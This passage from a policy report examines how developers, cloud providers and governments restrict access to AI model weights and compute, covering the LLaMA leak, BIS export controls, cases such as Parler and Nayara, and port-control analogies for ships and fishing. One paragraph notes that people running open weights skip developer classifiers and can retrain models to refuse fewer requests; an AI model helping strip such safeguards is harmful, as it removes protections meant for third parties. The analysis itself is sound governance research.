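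The original terms may still apply legally when someone adapts a model and drops them, since people who adapt a model usually cannot grant rights they don't have. But someone who downloads the adapted version may never learn that the original developer prohibited their use.

### Removing files and closing accounts

File hosts can also delete models. Hugging Face removed models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023, including one called "XiJinPing Singing". It publishes a list of removal requests from governments and companies, which had ten entries by November 2023. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Hugging Face at first redacted the record of one request. After journalists reported on the paper, the company revealed more and said that the rightsholder had made the request.

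Hosts rely heavily on users to report harmful models because there are too many uploads for staff to examine each one closely. Hugging Face says it removes models that break its rules, according to a guide by Australia's online safety regulator (eSafety Commissioner, *Hugging Face*). The guide also mentions reports of users uploading models that can make sexual images of people without their consent.

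Sanctions law affects accounts more than public files. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, does not serve developers in North Korea. In Crimea and the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk, it restricts private projects and paid services but lets people use public projects for personal communication. A US Treasury licence lets it offer its full service in Iran, except to sanctioned people and, generally, the government.

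GitHub took the same approach when it first restricted users in Iran, Syria and Crimea in 2019. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub Blocks Iran, Syria and Crimea-Based Users (Update)* reports that these users lost private projects and paid accounts but could still reach public code. GitHub judges location from evidence such as internet addresses and payment history, not nationality. It has no setting that restricts a project to certain countries, so a developer who wants to keep a file from Iran has to make the project private or store the file elsewhere.

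### What happened when companies tried to take models back

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Anyone could then download them through BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another.

Meta asked websites to remove copies, and GitHub took down a popular download tool after a copyright complaint, but BitTorrent users could still exchange the file. By 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that could run the smallest version of the model on a laptop. In June, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks of a leak.

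Nobody has a reliable count of the leaked copies, because BitTorrent keeps no central record. They mattered less after July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2, a better model that most people and companies could download and use commercially.

A quick withdrawal did not work much better for Microsoft. In April 2024, its researchers released WizardLM-2 and removed it about a day later because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the weights put them back online.

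Models banned from one site can reappear on another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face. People who knew where to look could still get the models, but the ban may have reduced casual use, because people browsing Civitai would no longer come across them.

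### The US control on closed weights

In January 2025, BIS's AI Diffusion Rule created a category of controlled technology, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the category covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4.

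Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country. BIS would have presumed approval for 18 foreign destinations, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, and denial everywhere else. Companies with headquarters in the US or those 18 destinations could have received the weights without a licence in most other countries, though not in China or others under a US arms embargo. An American cloud company could therefore have stored a leading model in Brazil, subject to security conditions, while a Brazilian company probably could not have obtained the weights.

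BIS tried to close two obvious routes around the control. It covered models trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US controls, as well as modified versions of those models. It also warned American cloud providers about serving US subsidiaries of foreign companies. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes the concern that a provider might train an advanced model for such a subsidiary inside the United States and hand over the weights, which the subsidiary could then send to its parent.

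The rule placed no new limits on using a model through an app or API. BIS cared about where the weights were stored and wanted customers around the world to keep using hosted models. By contrast, the June 2026 order to Anthropic restricted the use of models whose weights had not been moved.

BIS never enforced the control on weights because it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the month companies would have had to start complying. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the remote-access rule formally removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also removed the provision covering models trained abroad. The United States now has no export category specifically for model weights, although the June order suggests that officials may try to restrict individual models by letter.

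### Why the control did not cover published weights

King & Spalding notes that the control did not apply to open-weight models of any size, or to closed models below the threshold. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send a closed model above the threshold to one trusted customer in Brazil, but not to post the same weights online for anyone to download.

The exemption follows a general principle of US export law, which is that the regulations normally exclude published technology and software. Publishing means making something available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and posting it on a public website is enough. The principle protects open research, and requiring a licence to send a Chinese company a file would achieve little if the company could download it.

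A gated model may not meet this definition. If the developer approves each user by hand and the licence forbids users to share the weights, the model is arguably not available to the public without restrictions. A cautious developer might therefore refuse a gated model to a university on the Entity List, even though it would not need to refuse the university an ungated one.

BIS has made exceptions to the principle for some encryption software and for computer files that machines can use to make guns. It could try to do the same for weights, but a developer might argue that this violated its freedom of speech. In 1999, a federal appeals panel decided that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code. The court later withdrew the decision so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they decided it. Weights would be harder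 to defend as speech than source code, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way programmers read code.

BIS also had a policy reason for the exemption, citing a July 2024 report by another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, that recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them at that time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models available when BIS wrote the rule, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well below the threshold. Exempting open models probably did little to weaken the control in early 2025, but it would weaken the control more if developers began to publish models as capable as the closed ones BIS wanted to protect.

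### Can cloud providers refuse people who have the weights?

A downloaded model still needs a computer to run on. If the best open-weight models are too large for ordinary machines, their users may have to rent chips, and a cloud provider could refuse to rent to them.

The computer needs enough memory to hold the weights, plus some working space. Memory for the weights is roughly the number of weights times the bytes used for each. Developers often store each weight in one byte or half a byte to save space, usually with a small loss of quality. The table compares two models that OpenAI released in August 2025, one that DeepSeek released in January 2025, and a hypothetical model three times as large. The final column compares the hardware with the remote-access rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP.

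| Model | Number of weights | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can run it | Share of the rule's limit |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | About 14 GB | A good laptop | Not applicable |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | About 65 GB | One Nvidia H100 | 0.13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | About 670 GB | One server with eight H200s | 1.1% |
| Hypothetical model | 2 trillion | About 2,000 GB | Two such servers | 2.1% |

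WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power in a low-volume order without a licence. But the limit is high for someone who wants to run a finished model. A Chinese company could stay below it while renting 94 servers with eight H200s each, enough to run 94 copies of DeepSeek-R1, each of which can answer many users at once.

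The rule would not cover a criminal group in an unrestricted country. The group could rent a server under a false company name, and the provider would have little reason to investigate such a small order.

BIS could lower the limit to cover a single copy of DeepSeek-R1, but then data centres would have to check every customer who rented even one eight-chip server. Determined users could also buy their own hardware. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory, enough to run a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, although much more slowly than a data centre server would.

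Refusal by cloud providers would do more to stop large-scale use. A company needs thousands of chips to offer an open-weight model to tens of millions of people, and a group might also need thousands to run thousands of copies at the same time to search for software flaws. A provider will notice orders of that size.

Someone who runs the model themselves also avoids the safeguards that sellers add to hosted models. They don't have to use the developer's classifiers, and they can retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. Retraining it this way usually takes far less computing than the original training, so the cloud limit is unlikely to prevent it.

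### How far open-weight models are behind

Refusing someone a hosted model achieves little if they can download one that is just as good. Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, it estimated the average gap at about three months, using an index that combines results from many tests.

These estimates used different methods, so they don't prove that the gap shrank by nine months. They also predate Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra. Open-weight models could be close behind on general tests and still much worse at finding and exploiting software flaws. Developers may also tune a model to do well on popular tests, which would make it look closer to the leaders than it is.

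If downloadable models were three months behind hosted ones in hacking ability, refusing attackers a hosted model would give defenders about that long to find and fix flaws before attackers could download something similar. Anthropic released Mythos early to selected companies for this purpose. A year would be far more useful, since many organisations take months to install fixes. A developer could lengthen the delay by keeping its own weights closed, but it cannot control when a competitor publishes a comparable model.

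## When may a provider refuse, and how can a customer object?

The law requires some refusals, permits most and forbids a few. A Malaysian data centre without a BIS licence has to refuse a Chinese company that wants 1,000 Nvidia H100s. When Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit in 2025, its terms of service gave it grounds to do so, but no sanctions law required it. An EU company that drops an Iranian customer to comply with certain US sanctions breaks EU law.

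If the law excludes a customer, it has to hope for a licence or challenge the government. If the provider itself chose to refuse, the customer can complain to the provider or sue over the contract.

### What the contract allows

Companies in the United States and Europe can generally choose their customers. A rejected applicant has no contract and usually no legal claim. An existing customer has a contract, but the provider normally wrote it. Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend a customer at once for breaking its acceptable-use rules, or end the contract without giving a reason after a notice period such as 30 days. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

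These terms decided an early round of the dispute between Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. AWS said Parler had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend all services just before midnight the next day. Parler, which claimed 15 million user accounts, went offline overnight.

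Parler sued on 11 January and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to restore service while the case continued. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), a company normally has to show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the public interest and fairness between the parties both favour an injunction.

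Parler relied on a clause that gave either side 30 days to fix a breach. But the next clause let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and any breach by Parler gave AWS that right. Parler didn't deny that some posts broke AWS's rules, and it acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence.

The judge refused the injunction on 21 January without deciding who would win the case. Parler could continue its lawsuit, but in the meantime it depended on a Russian-owned service for a bare-bones website, according to Rosenblatt's *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (2021). Parler returned on another company's servers in mid-February, after about five weeks, and dropped the federal case in March to sue in a state court. It had also argued that AWS's decision made other hosts unwilling to take it, according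 to Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler*.

Microsoft took longer to act on the Israeli unit. The Guardian reported the unit's use of Azure on 6 August 2025. Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms prohibit storing data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians, and on 15 August it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the allegations. In September, a senior executive told Israel's defence ministry what the review had found so far. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Microsoft told its staff the following week that it had disabled the services.

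GeekWire reports that Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel. The ministry doesn't appear to have gone to court, and it would have had little to gain, since the unit had reportedly already moved its data. Microsoft had better grounds for its decision because it spent seven weeks checking, but this also gave the unit time to move its data.

### Limits on the freedom to choose

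Competition law sometimes limits a provider's freedom to refuse a customer. In the United States, a single company may usually refuse to deal with another, but two companies may not agree to exclude a competitor. Parler alleged that AWS had cut it off to help Twitter. The judge called its evidence "dwindlingly slight". AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service, and an AWS executive swore that the two companies had never discussed Parler.

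In the EU, a dominant company may have to supply a competitor if the service is indispensable, refusal would eliminate competition and the company has no objective reason to refuse. In 2025, the EU's highest court dropped the indispensability requirement for certain platforms that a dominant company had built for others to use. The case concerned Google's refusal to make its car software work with another company's app. A refused cloud customer might use the same argument, but it would first have to show that the provider was dominant, and the provider could still cite security as its reason.

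Anti-discrimination law limits the criteria a provider may use to refuse customers. US law bans racial discrimination in contracts, and the Supreme Court interprets race here to include ancestry and ethnic characteristics. A provider can refuse a company because its headquarters are in Beijing, but it would risk a lawsuit if it rejected American customers because they have Chinese surnames.

The EU's rules on geo-blocking (refusing or redirecting customers because of where they are) cover cloud services. Unless the law requires it, a provider may not refuse a customer for being established in another EU country if the customer is buying for its own use. A provider that serves German companies therefore could not reject Hungarian ones because it considered Hungary riskier. The rules don't protect companies established in China. They probably don't prevent Anthropic from refusing a Chinese-owned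 company in Dublin either, because Anthropic objects to the company's owners, not its location.

Parler could not claim that AWS had violated its constitutional right to free speech, because that right restricts only the government. But the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that officials may not threaten private companies, such as cloud providers, to make them punish someone's speech.

### When sanctions may not apply

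A provider may cut off a customer because of a sanctions law that does not clearly apply to the provider. On 18 July 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that also runs more than 6,750 petrol stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13 per cent of Nayara, just below the 50 per cent ownership test, but the test did not matter because the EU had listed Nayara itself. Later that month, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, which said it had received no warning.

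Nayara bought its services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, which EU sanctions would not normally bind, and Nayara complained of a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, as The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports. If Microsoft ran part of the service from Ireland or used staff there, the EU ban may have covered the service. Microsoft did not answer press questions about the case, according to WorldECR (2025).

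Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an interim injunction under India's arbitration law. On 28 July the court issued notice to Microsoft, which restored the services two days later, before the hearing. *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services* (Yadav, 2025) reports that the judge let the company withdraw its petition because the services were back, and gave it permission to return if the problem recurred. Nayara wrongly claimed that the court had decided in its favour. No court decided whether the sanctions had required the suspension.

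Restoring Microsoft's services solved only part of Nayara's problem. The refinery had to reduce its output because it lacked fuel storage and ship owners wanted to end their contracts, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

### When two laws conflict

The EU passed its Blocking Statute in 1996 to protect European companies from US sanctions against Cuba, Iran and Libya. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025), a legal brief by a Palestinian human rights group, explains that the statute forbids EU companies from complying, directly or indirectly, with the foreign laws listed in its annex. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if disobeying the foreign law would cause serious damage. The annex does not include US controls on advanced chips, so the statute does not protect a Chinese company that loses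 access to a data centre in Frankfurt because of those controls.

A German telecoms case shows how the statute works for a refused customer. In 2018, Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with a branch of Bank Melli Iran, just after the United States reimposed sanctions on the bank. The EU's highest court decided in 2021 that a provider normally need not give a reason for ending a contract. But if the evidence suggests that the provider was obeying sanctions listed in the annex, it must prove that it had another reason. If it cannot, a national court may declare the termination void, after considering whether this would cause the provider disproportionate losses.

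The Deutsche Telekom group earned about half its revenue in the United States, and the maximum German fine for breaking the Blocking Statute was 500,000 euros, so a provider in that position has much more to fear from the US government than from the German government.

China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids organisations and individuals from carrying out foreign governments' "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations. Those harmed can sue in a Chinese court for compensation and an order to stop the violation.

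Suppose an operator in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s to a developer in Shanghai and cannot get a BIS licence. To comply with the remote-access rule, it has to cut the service to 757 chips. The developer could sue in China over the other 243. It is uncertain whether a Chinese court would apply the law to a control on American chips. An operator with no business or property in China could probably ignore a judgment against it, but a global cloud company with offices in Beijing could not.

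European providers may soon have to choose between the EU and the United States over the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May, the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to the Swiss service Proton Mail. *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (De Martin, 2025) reproduces the passage from the Associated Press report.

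Microsoft (2025) answered that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never suspended its services to the court. Khan lost his account in both versions of events, but they differ on whether Microsoft or the court disconnected it. A Microsoft executive told British MPs in February 2026 that the court had made the decision (Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)), but the company has reportedly since withdrawn this evidence as inaccurate. It is also unclear how much warning Khan received, and no court appears to have ruled on the matter.

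The ICC responded by replacing Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*. At a Microsoft event in October 2026, the lawyer David Newman said that US law contains no standing "kill switch" for technology abroad (Cybernews' *Every law enforcement data request crosses his desk*). That may be true of whole countries, but a sanctions listing can act much like a kill switch for a single customer. Sanctioned ICC judges have also lost Google accounts and credit cards, according to a Guardian article copied in Holburn (2026), *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed*.

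On 9 October 2026, the United States extended the sanctions to the court itself. Anews' *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions* (2026) reports that a temporary exemption for certain transactions expires on 7 April 2027. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the Commission to activate the Blocking Statute before then. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, considers activation a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating as Kallas Calls Blocking Statute* (2026). As of 4 December, the Commission had told EU companies to keep serving the court but had not activated the statute.

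Activation would give the ICC a legal claim against a European provider that stopped serving it because of the sanctions, but would not protect that provider from US penalties. It would bind Microsoft's Irish subsidiary but not its American parent, which must obey US law.

### Reasons and appeals in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some refused customers a right to reasons and an appeal. Its duties depend on the kind of service:

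| Provider | Reasons | Internal appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider that stores customers' data | Required when it acts over illegal or prohibited content | Not required |
| Site that publishes users' files, such as Hugging Face | Required on the same grounds | Required, unless the company is small |
| Seller of a hosted model | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Chip seller | Not required | Not required |

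Where the act requires a company to offer an appeal, customers have at least six months to complain, and the company may not leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software. Customers can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision does not bind either side.

The act would have helped a European company in Parler's position get reasons, because AWS objected to what Parler's users had posted. It does much less for the customers who matter most in AI governance, because it protects customers in the EU and requires reasons only when a provider objects to information the customer has supplied. The act does not require an explanation from a cloud provider that closes an account because its owner is headquartered in China, or from a developer that denies someone access to a gated model.

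If a fully automated identity check locks an individual out of a service and this significantly affects them, EU data protection law may also allow them to demand that a person review the decision.

### Challenging an export control

A licence could make an otherwise illegal sale legal, but the exporter or data centre normally applies for it, not the restricted customer. A Chinese developer, for example, cannot make a data centre operator in Malaysia apply, and the operator may decide that one customer isn't worth the paperwork or the attention from BIS.

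The US government is supposed to decide an application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days. If BIS intends to refuse, it tells the applicant why, as far as national security allows, and gives it 20 days to respond. After a refusal, the applicant has 45 days to appeal to a more senior Commerce Department official. A company on the Entity List can separately ask to be removed.

Challenging BIS in court is harder. An affected company can usually ask a judge to overturn a US agency's decision as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. The Export Control Reform Act removes this right for nearly everything BIS does under it, including licence refusals and Entity List decisions. It also lets BIS issue rules without first seeking public comments, as agencies normally must. The main exception is penalties. BIS must offer a hearing before it fines a company, and the company can dispute BIS's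 reading of the law at that hearing.

Courts can still hear claims that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, but these rarely succeed. BIS put a subsidiary of the textile company Esquel on the Entity List in July 2020 over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. Esquel argued that the law did not allow listings for human rights reasons. Two years later, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing because BIS had not made an error extreme enough for such a claim to succeed.

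A customer under Treasury sanctions has a better chance, because courts can review those decisions in the ordinary way. A Chinese developer could ask a judge to examine the evidence if the Treasury froze its assets, but probably not if BIS put it on the Entity List. In the EU, a listed company such as Nayara can challenge its listing at the General Court, where the EU must produce enough evidence to support its reasons.

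### Speed and secrecy against notice and appeal

Governments and providers have good reasons to act before they explain. A customer with a week's warning can copy its data, open accounts elsewhere or destroy evidence. An explanation may expose an intelligence source or reveal how the provider detected the customer, which would help others avoid detection.

These arguments are less convincing against giving any explanation than against giving advance warning. A provider can suspend an account first and give reasons the next day, leaving out the sensitive details. US courts have required something similar of the government. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. Two years later, an appeals court decided that Ralls had a constitutional right to see and answer the unclassified evidence. But Ralls had property in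 the United States, and a foreign customer without property or a presence there may have no such right.

The main reason to allow appeals is that providers make mistakes. In the earlier example of a classifier that looks for hidden training, three of every four flagged customers were innocent. A customer that the provider has confused with another company cannot correct the error unless someone tells it what the error is. Penalties already push providers to refuse too many customers, so providers have little reason to reconsider a refusal unless the customer can appeal.

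Reviewing a refusal need not take long. The judge in Seattle decided on Parler's request in 10 days, and Microsoft restored Nayara's services two days after the Delhi court issued its notice. Delay in cutting off access matters most when a customer is about to download the weights of a powerful model. It matters much less when a company is partway through a 90-day training run, because an extra week would let it complete only about 8 per cent of the work. The remote-access rule gives data centres 90 days to get licences for existing customers, whereas the June 2026 order to Anthropic took effect at once.

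## What do port controls on ships show?

European ports have refused ships for decades under rules that set out which ships to ban, for how long, and how an owner can get a ban lifted. Ports took on the job of policing ships because the countries responsible for them often neglect to do it.

That country is the flag state, where the owner registers the ship. *Port State Control as a Deterrent to Substandard Shipping* explains that each country decides which ships may fly its flag and has a duty to police them. But owners can choose a country that does little policing. American owners who moved ships to Panama's registry early in the twentieth century escaped US rules on lifeboats and crews, and paid much lower wages. The first foreign ship on Panama's registry, the Belen Quezada, smuggled alcohol between Canada and the United States during Prohibition.

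A cargo ship has to dock somewhere to load and unload, wherever it is registered, and a country can set conditions for using its ports. Under port state control, a country can inspect or detain a foreign ship in its ports, or refuse it entry. Inspectors mainly enforce international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions. A ship registered in a country that has not joined a convention gets no easier treatment, so an owner can't avoid the convention's standards at these ports by registering the ship there.

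A country that inspected ships strictly while its neighbours did not might lose traffic to them. In 1982, European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), under which they divide up inspections and share the results. It now has 28 members, including Canada and the United Kingdom, although Russia has been suspended since May 2022.

### How the EU bans a ship

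The EU made this system binding on its members through Directive 2009/16/EC. Under the European Union's *Directive amending Directive 2009/16/EC on port State control* (2024), inspectors choose ships with a points system. A ship gets two points if its flag has a poor record and two if its operating company does. It gets one point for each of these:

- it is more than 12 years old;
- it is a riskier type, such as an oil tanker or passenger ship;
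- its certificates come from a poorly rated inspection body;
- it has had at least two detentions in the past 36 months;
- one inspection in that time found more than six defects;
- one inspection in that time found more than two environmental defects.

A ship with five points or more is high-risk, and inspectors must normally examine it if it calls at a port after six months without an inspection. The interval is 12 months for standard-risk ships and 36 months for low-risk ones. A 20-year-old oil tanker with a poorly rated flag has four points, so a second detention would make it high-risk.

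The Paris MoU currently rates flags by how often inspectors detain their ships, with an allowance for bad luck. It puts a flag on its black list if the number of detentions over three years exceeds this limit, where N is the number of inspections:

0.07 × N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

The formula treats a detention rate of 7 per cent as acceptable and adds a margin, which is proportionally larger for flags with few inspections. Ships flying Cameroon's flag were inspected 138 times from 2023 to 2025, so their limit was 15 detentions, but they were detained 44 times. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which register large numbers of foreign-owned ships, are all on the white list of well-performing flags. The amended directive uses a newer method that sorts flags into high, medium and low performers.

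When inspectors detain a ship, it has to stay in port until someone fixes its serious defects. Repeated detentions lead to a ban from every port and anchorage in the EU:

| What happened | Shortest ban | Extra conditions for return |
|---|---|---|
| Third detention within 36 months for a low-performing flag, or 24 months for any other flag | 3 months | None |
| Second ban | 12 months | None |
| Another detention after the second ban | 24 months | A high-performing flag and company, and certificates from an EU-recognised body |
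| Another detention after the third ban, with a low- or medium-performing flag | Permanent | No return |
| The ship leaves port in breach of its detention conditions, or does not go to the agreed repair yard | 12 months | None |

A ship's third ban becomes permanent if the ship does not meet the extra conditions once 24 months have passed. The rules are slightly more lenient for ships with high-performing flags. When such a ship fails its first inspection after a third ban, it is banned for another 24 months if an EU-recognised body issued its certificates, and permanently otherwise.

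Before a banned ship can return, its owner must apply to the country that imposed the ban, normally at least a month before the ban ends. The application must include a statement from the flag state that the ship meets the conventions, based on a visit by the flag state's surveyor. The flag state cannot delegate this statement to a private inspection body, so a ban makes a neglectful flag state do some of the inspection work itself. The ship then undergoes an expanded inspection at its next port in the region.

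Owners can appeal a ban, but it stays in force during the appeal. A port may still admit a banned ship in an emergency, to prevent pollution or for repairs. The country that imposes a ban must tell the flag state and the other Paris MoU members, and enter the ban in a shared database.

The 2009 version of the directive allowed bans for repeated detention only for ships whose flags were on the black or grey list. The amendment extends these bans to ships with well-rated flags. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/3099* (2024), the amendment entered into force on 5 January 2025, and member states have until 6 July 2027 to put it into national law.

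### How ports refuse illegally caught fish

These rules leave out most fishing vessels. The EU directive excludes those under 24 metres and lets countries choose whether to inspect larger ones. In the early 1990s, governments began to emphasise ports as a way to manage fisheries (Doulman and Swan, 2012, *A guide to the background and implementation of the 2009 FAO Agreement*). This led to the *Agreement on Port State Measures* (2009), which countries negotiated through the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and which took effect in June 2016. More than 100 countries are members, counting each EU country separately.

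The agreement sets out a sequence of checks and refusals:

1. Each country names the ports that foreign fishing vessels may ask to enter.
2. A vessel requests entry in advance, stating its identity, its fishing licences and the catch on board.
3. The port state allows or denies entry. If it has sufficient proof of illegal fishing, it must deny entry or admit the vessel only for inspection and enforcement.
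4. If a vessel in port has no valid licence, or there is clear evidence that its catch is illegal, the port state must deny it services such as landing fish, refuelling and resupply.
5. The port state inspects some of the vessels it admits and sends the results to the flag state and other authorities concerned. It also tells the flag state when it denies entry.

A vessel in distress may still enter port, and the port may not withhold services essential to the crew's safety or health. FAO's text defines vessels to include ships used for "fishing related activities". This covers refrigerated ships that collect fish from other boats at sea, so a fishing crew cannot avoid the rules just by sending its catch ashore on another ship. The agreement exempts subsistence fishers from a neighbouring country if the two governments cooperate. It only encourages similar measures for a country's own fleet,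 according to the U.S. *Senate Treaty Document 112-4*.

A port that turns a vessel away cannot inspect its catch and records, much as a cloud provider can no longer see what a refused customer does. The port can instead admit the vessel but refuse it fuel, which lets it collect evidence and still makes illegal fishing more expensive.

### Do inspections and bans work?

Bans are rare. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found defects in 9,879 of them, detained ships 688 times and banned 19 ships, or about one ban for every 36 detentions. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published* (2019) reports 32 bans in 2017 and 24 in 2018. The number fell to 10 in 2020, when the pandemic reduced inspections, and stayed between 11 and 15 for the next four years.

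This low number could mean that the threat of a ban persuades owners to repair their ships. It could also mean that owners of bad ships scrap them or keep them away.

The requirement for three detentions also keeps the number low, because it mostly affects ships with consistently poor records. Suppose a ship has six inspections in 36 months, each with the same independent chance of ending in detention. At a detention rate of 30 per cent, close to the rates for Cameroon and Tanzania, the chance of at least three detentions is about 26 per cent. At the Paris MoU's average rate of 4.18 per cent, it is about 0.13 per cent.

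There is some evidence that ships improve after inspection. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) used 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. Across 874 repeated inspections, it found 63 per cent fewer reported defects than at the previous inspection.

That large fall probably overstates the effect of inspection. A ship inspected at its worst would tend to look better next time even without the inspection. The comparison also leaves out ships that never returned, which may have included some of the worst.

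According to SWZ Maritime, annual defects under the Paris MoU dropped from roughly 80,000 in 2008 to 41,000 in 2017, while inspections fell from about 24,000 to 18,000. Defects per inspection fell from 3.3 to 2.3, even though the authorities had begun to concentrate on riskier ships. By 2025, the rate had risen back to 3.1. The Paris MoU found no particular type of defect that explains the recent rise in detentions, and warns that the increase may indicate falling standards.

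The effect on accidents is harder to establish. *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) credits port controls with a major role in the decline in shipping accidents over the previous decade. But the 42,000 records it analysed, from 18 countries around the Indian Ocean, cover inspections and the defects found in them, not accidents.

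The Tokyo MoU, a similar arrangement in Asia and the Pacific, cites the correlation between its detention rate and falling casualties as proof of its success (*Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*). Newer ships and better navigation equipment could also have reduced accidents, so the correlation does not prove this.

Inspectors may also be examining the wrong ships. TradeWinds reports a study in which more than 70 per cent of vessels involved in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected that year. Some would not have been due for inspection, since a low-risk ship can go three years without one. A follow-up study suggests that better predictions could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss. Its model gives less weight to past detentions and more to the kinds of ship that have serious accidents.

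All these studies concern inspection. Bans would be much harder to evaluate separately because the Paris MoU's members imposed only 80 from 2020 to 2025. The evidence therefore supports regular checks better than it supports bans.

### Ports of convenience

A shipowner banned from Europe can still trade elsewhere. Some ports, known as ports of convenience, attract ships because their checks are weak. The term is especially common in fisheries, where campaigners long applied it to Las Palmas in Spain's Canary Islands because of illegally caught fish from West Africa.

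Regional detention rates are weak evidence of where banned ships go. Inspectors in Black Sea MoU countries detained ships in 6.78 per cent of inspections in 2025, compared with 4.18 per cent under the Paris MoU, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. Banned ships may have moved there, but the Black Sea may also have an older fleet or stricter inspectors, and the war between Russia and Ukraine has disrupted shipping. A port of convenience might even have a very low detention rate, because its inspectors would find few reasons to detain ships. To measure how much traffic moves, researchers would have to follow individual ships after a ban and compare them with similar ships that were not banned.

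Enforcement also varies within the EU, where *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) found significant differences between member states in how often they detected defects and detained ships. An owner might therefore avoid a third detention by choosing ports carefully, even though a ban would apply across the whole EU.

Other ships avoid the ports. The Paris MoU warns that some substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping at a port, so its members do not inspect them. By October 2025, the EU had used sanctions to ban 557 ships linked to Russia's oil trade from its ports. Many could keep working because they carried oil to India and China and did not need to unload in Europe.

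A growing number of ships also have false registrations and certificates. According to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026), the Paris MoU's committee decided in May 2026 to develop guidance on handling them. An inspector can board a suspicious ship and look for evidence of its real identity, but only if it comes into port.

### Cards for countries

The EU also pressures countries that tolerate illegal fishing. A 2008 regulation, which has applied since 2010, lets the European Commission give a country a "yellow card", a formal warning that starts talks about reforms. If the country does not improve, it can get a "red card", and EU members then refuse fish caught by its vessels. The EU looks at how the country controls its ports, waters and seafood trade, as well as its own fleet.

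The European Commission gave Thailand a yellow card in April 2015. Thailand passed a new fisheries law, required satellite tracking on larger boats and set up inspection centres in its ports, and the Commission withdrew the card in January 2019. Sri Lanka lost access to the EU market for its fish in early 2015 and got it back in June 2016 after reforms. Cambodia, which had little fish trade with Europe to lose, received a red card in 2014 and still had it in 2025.

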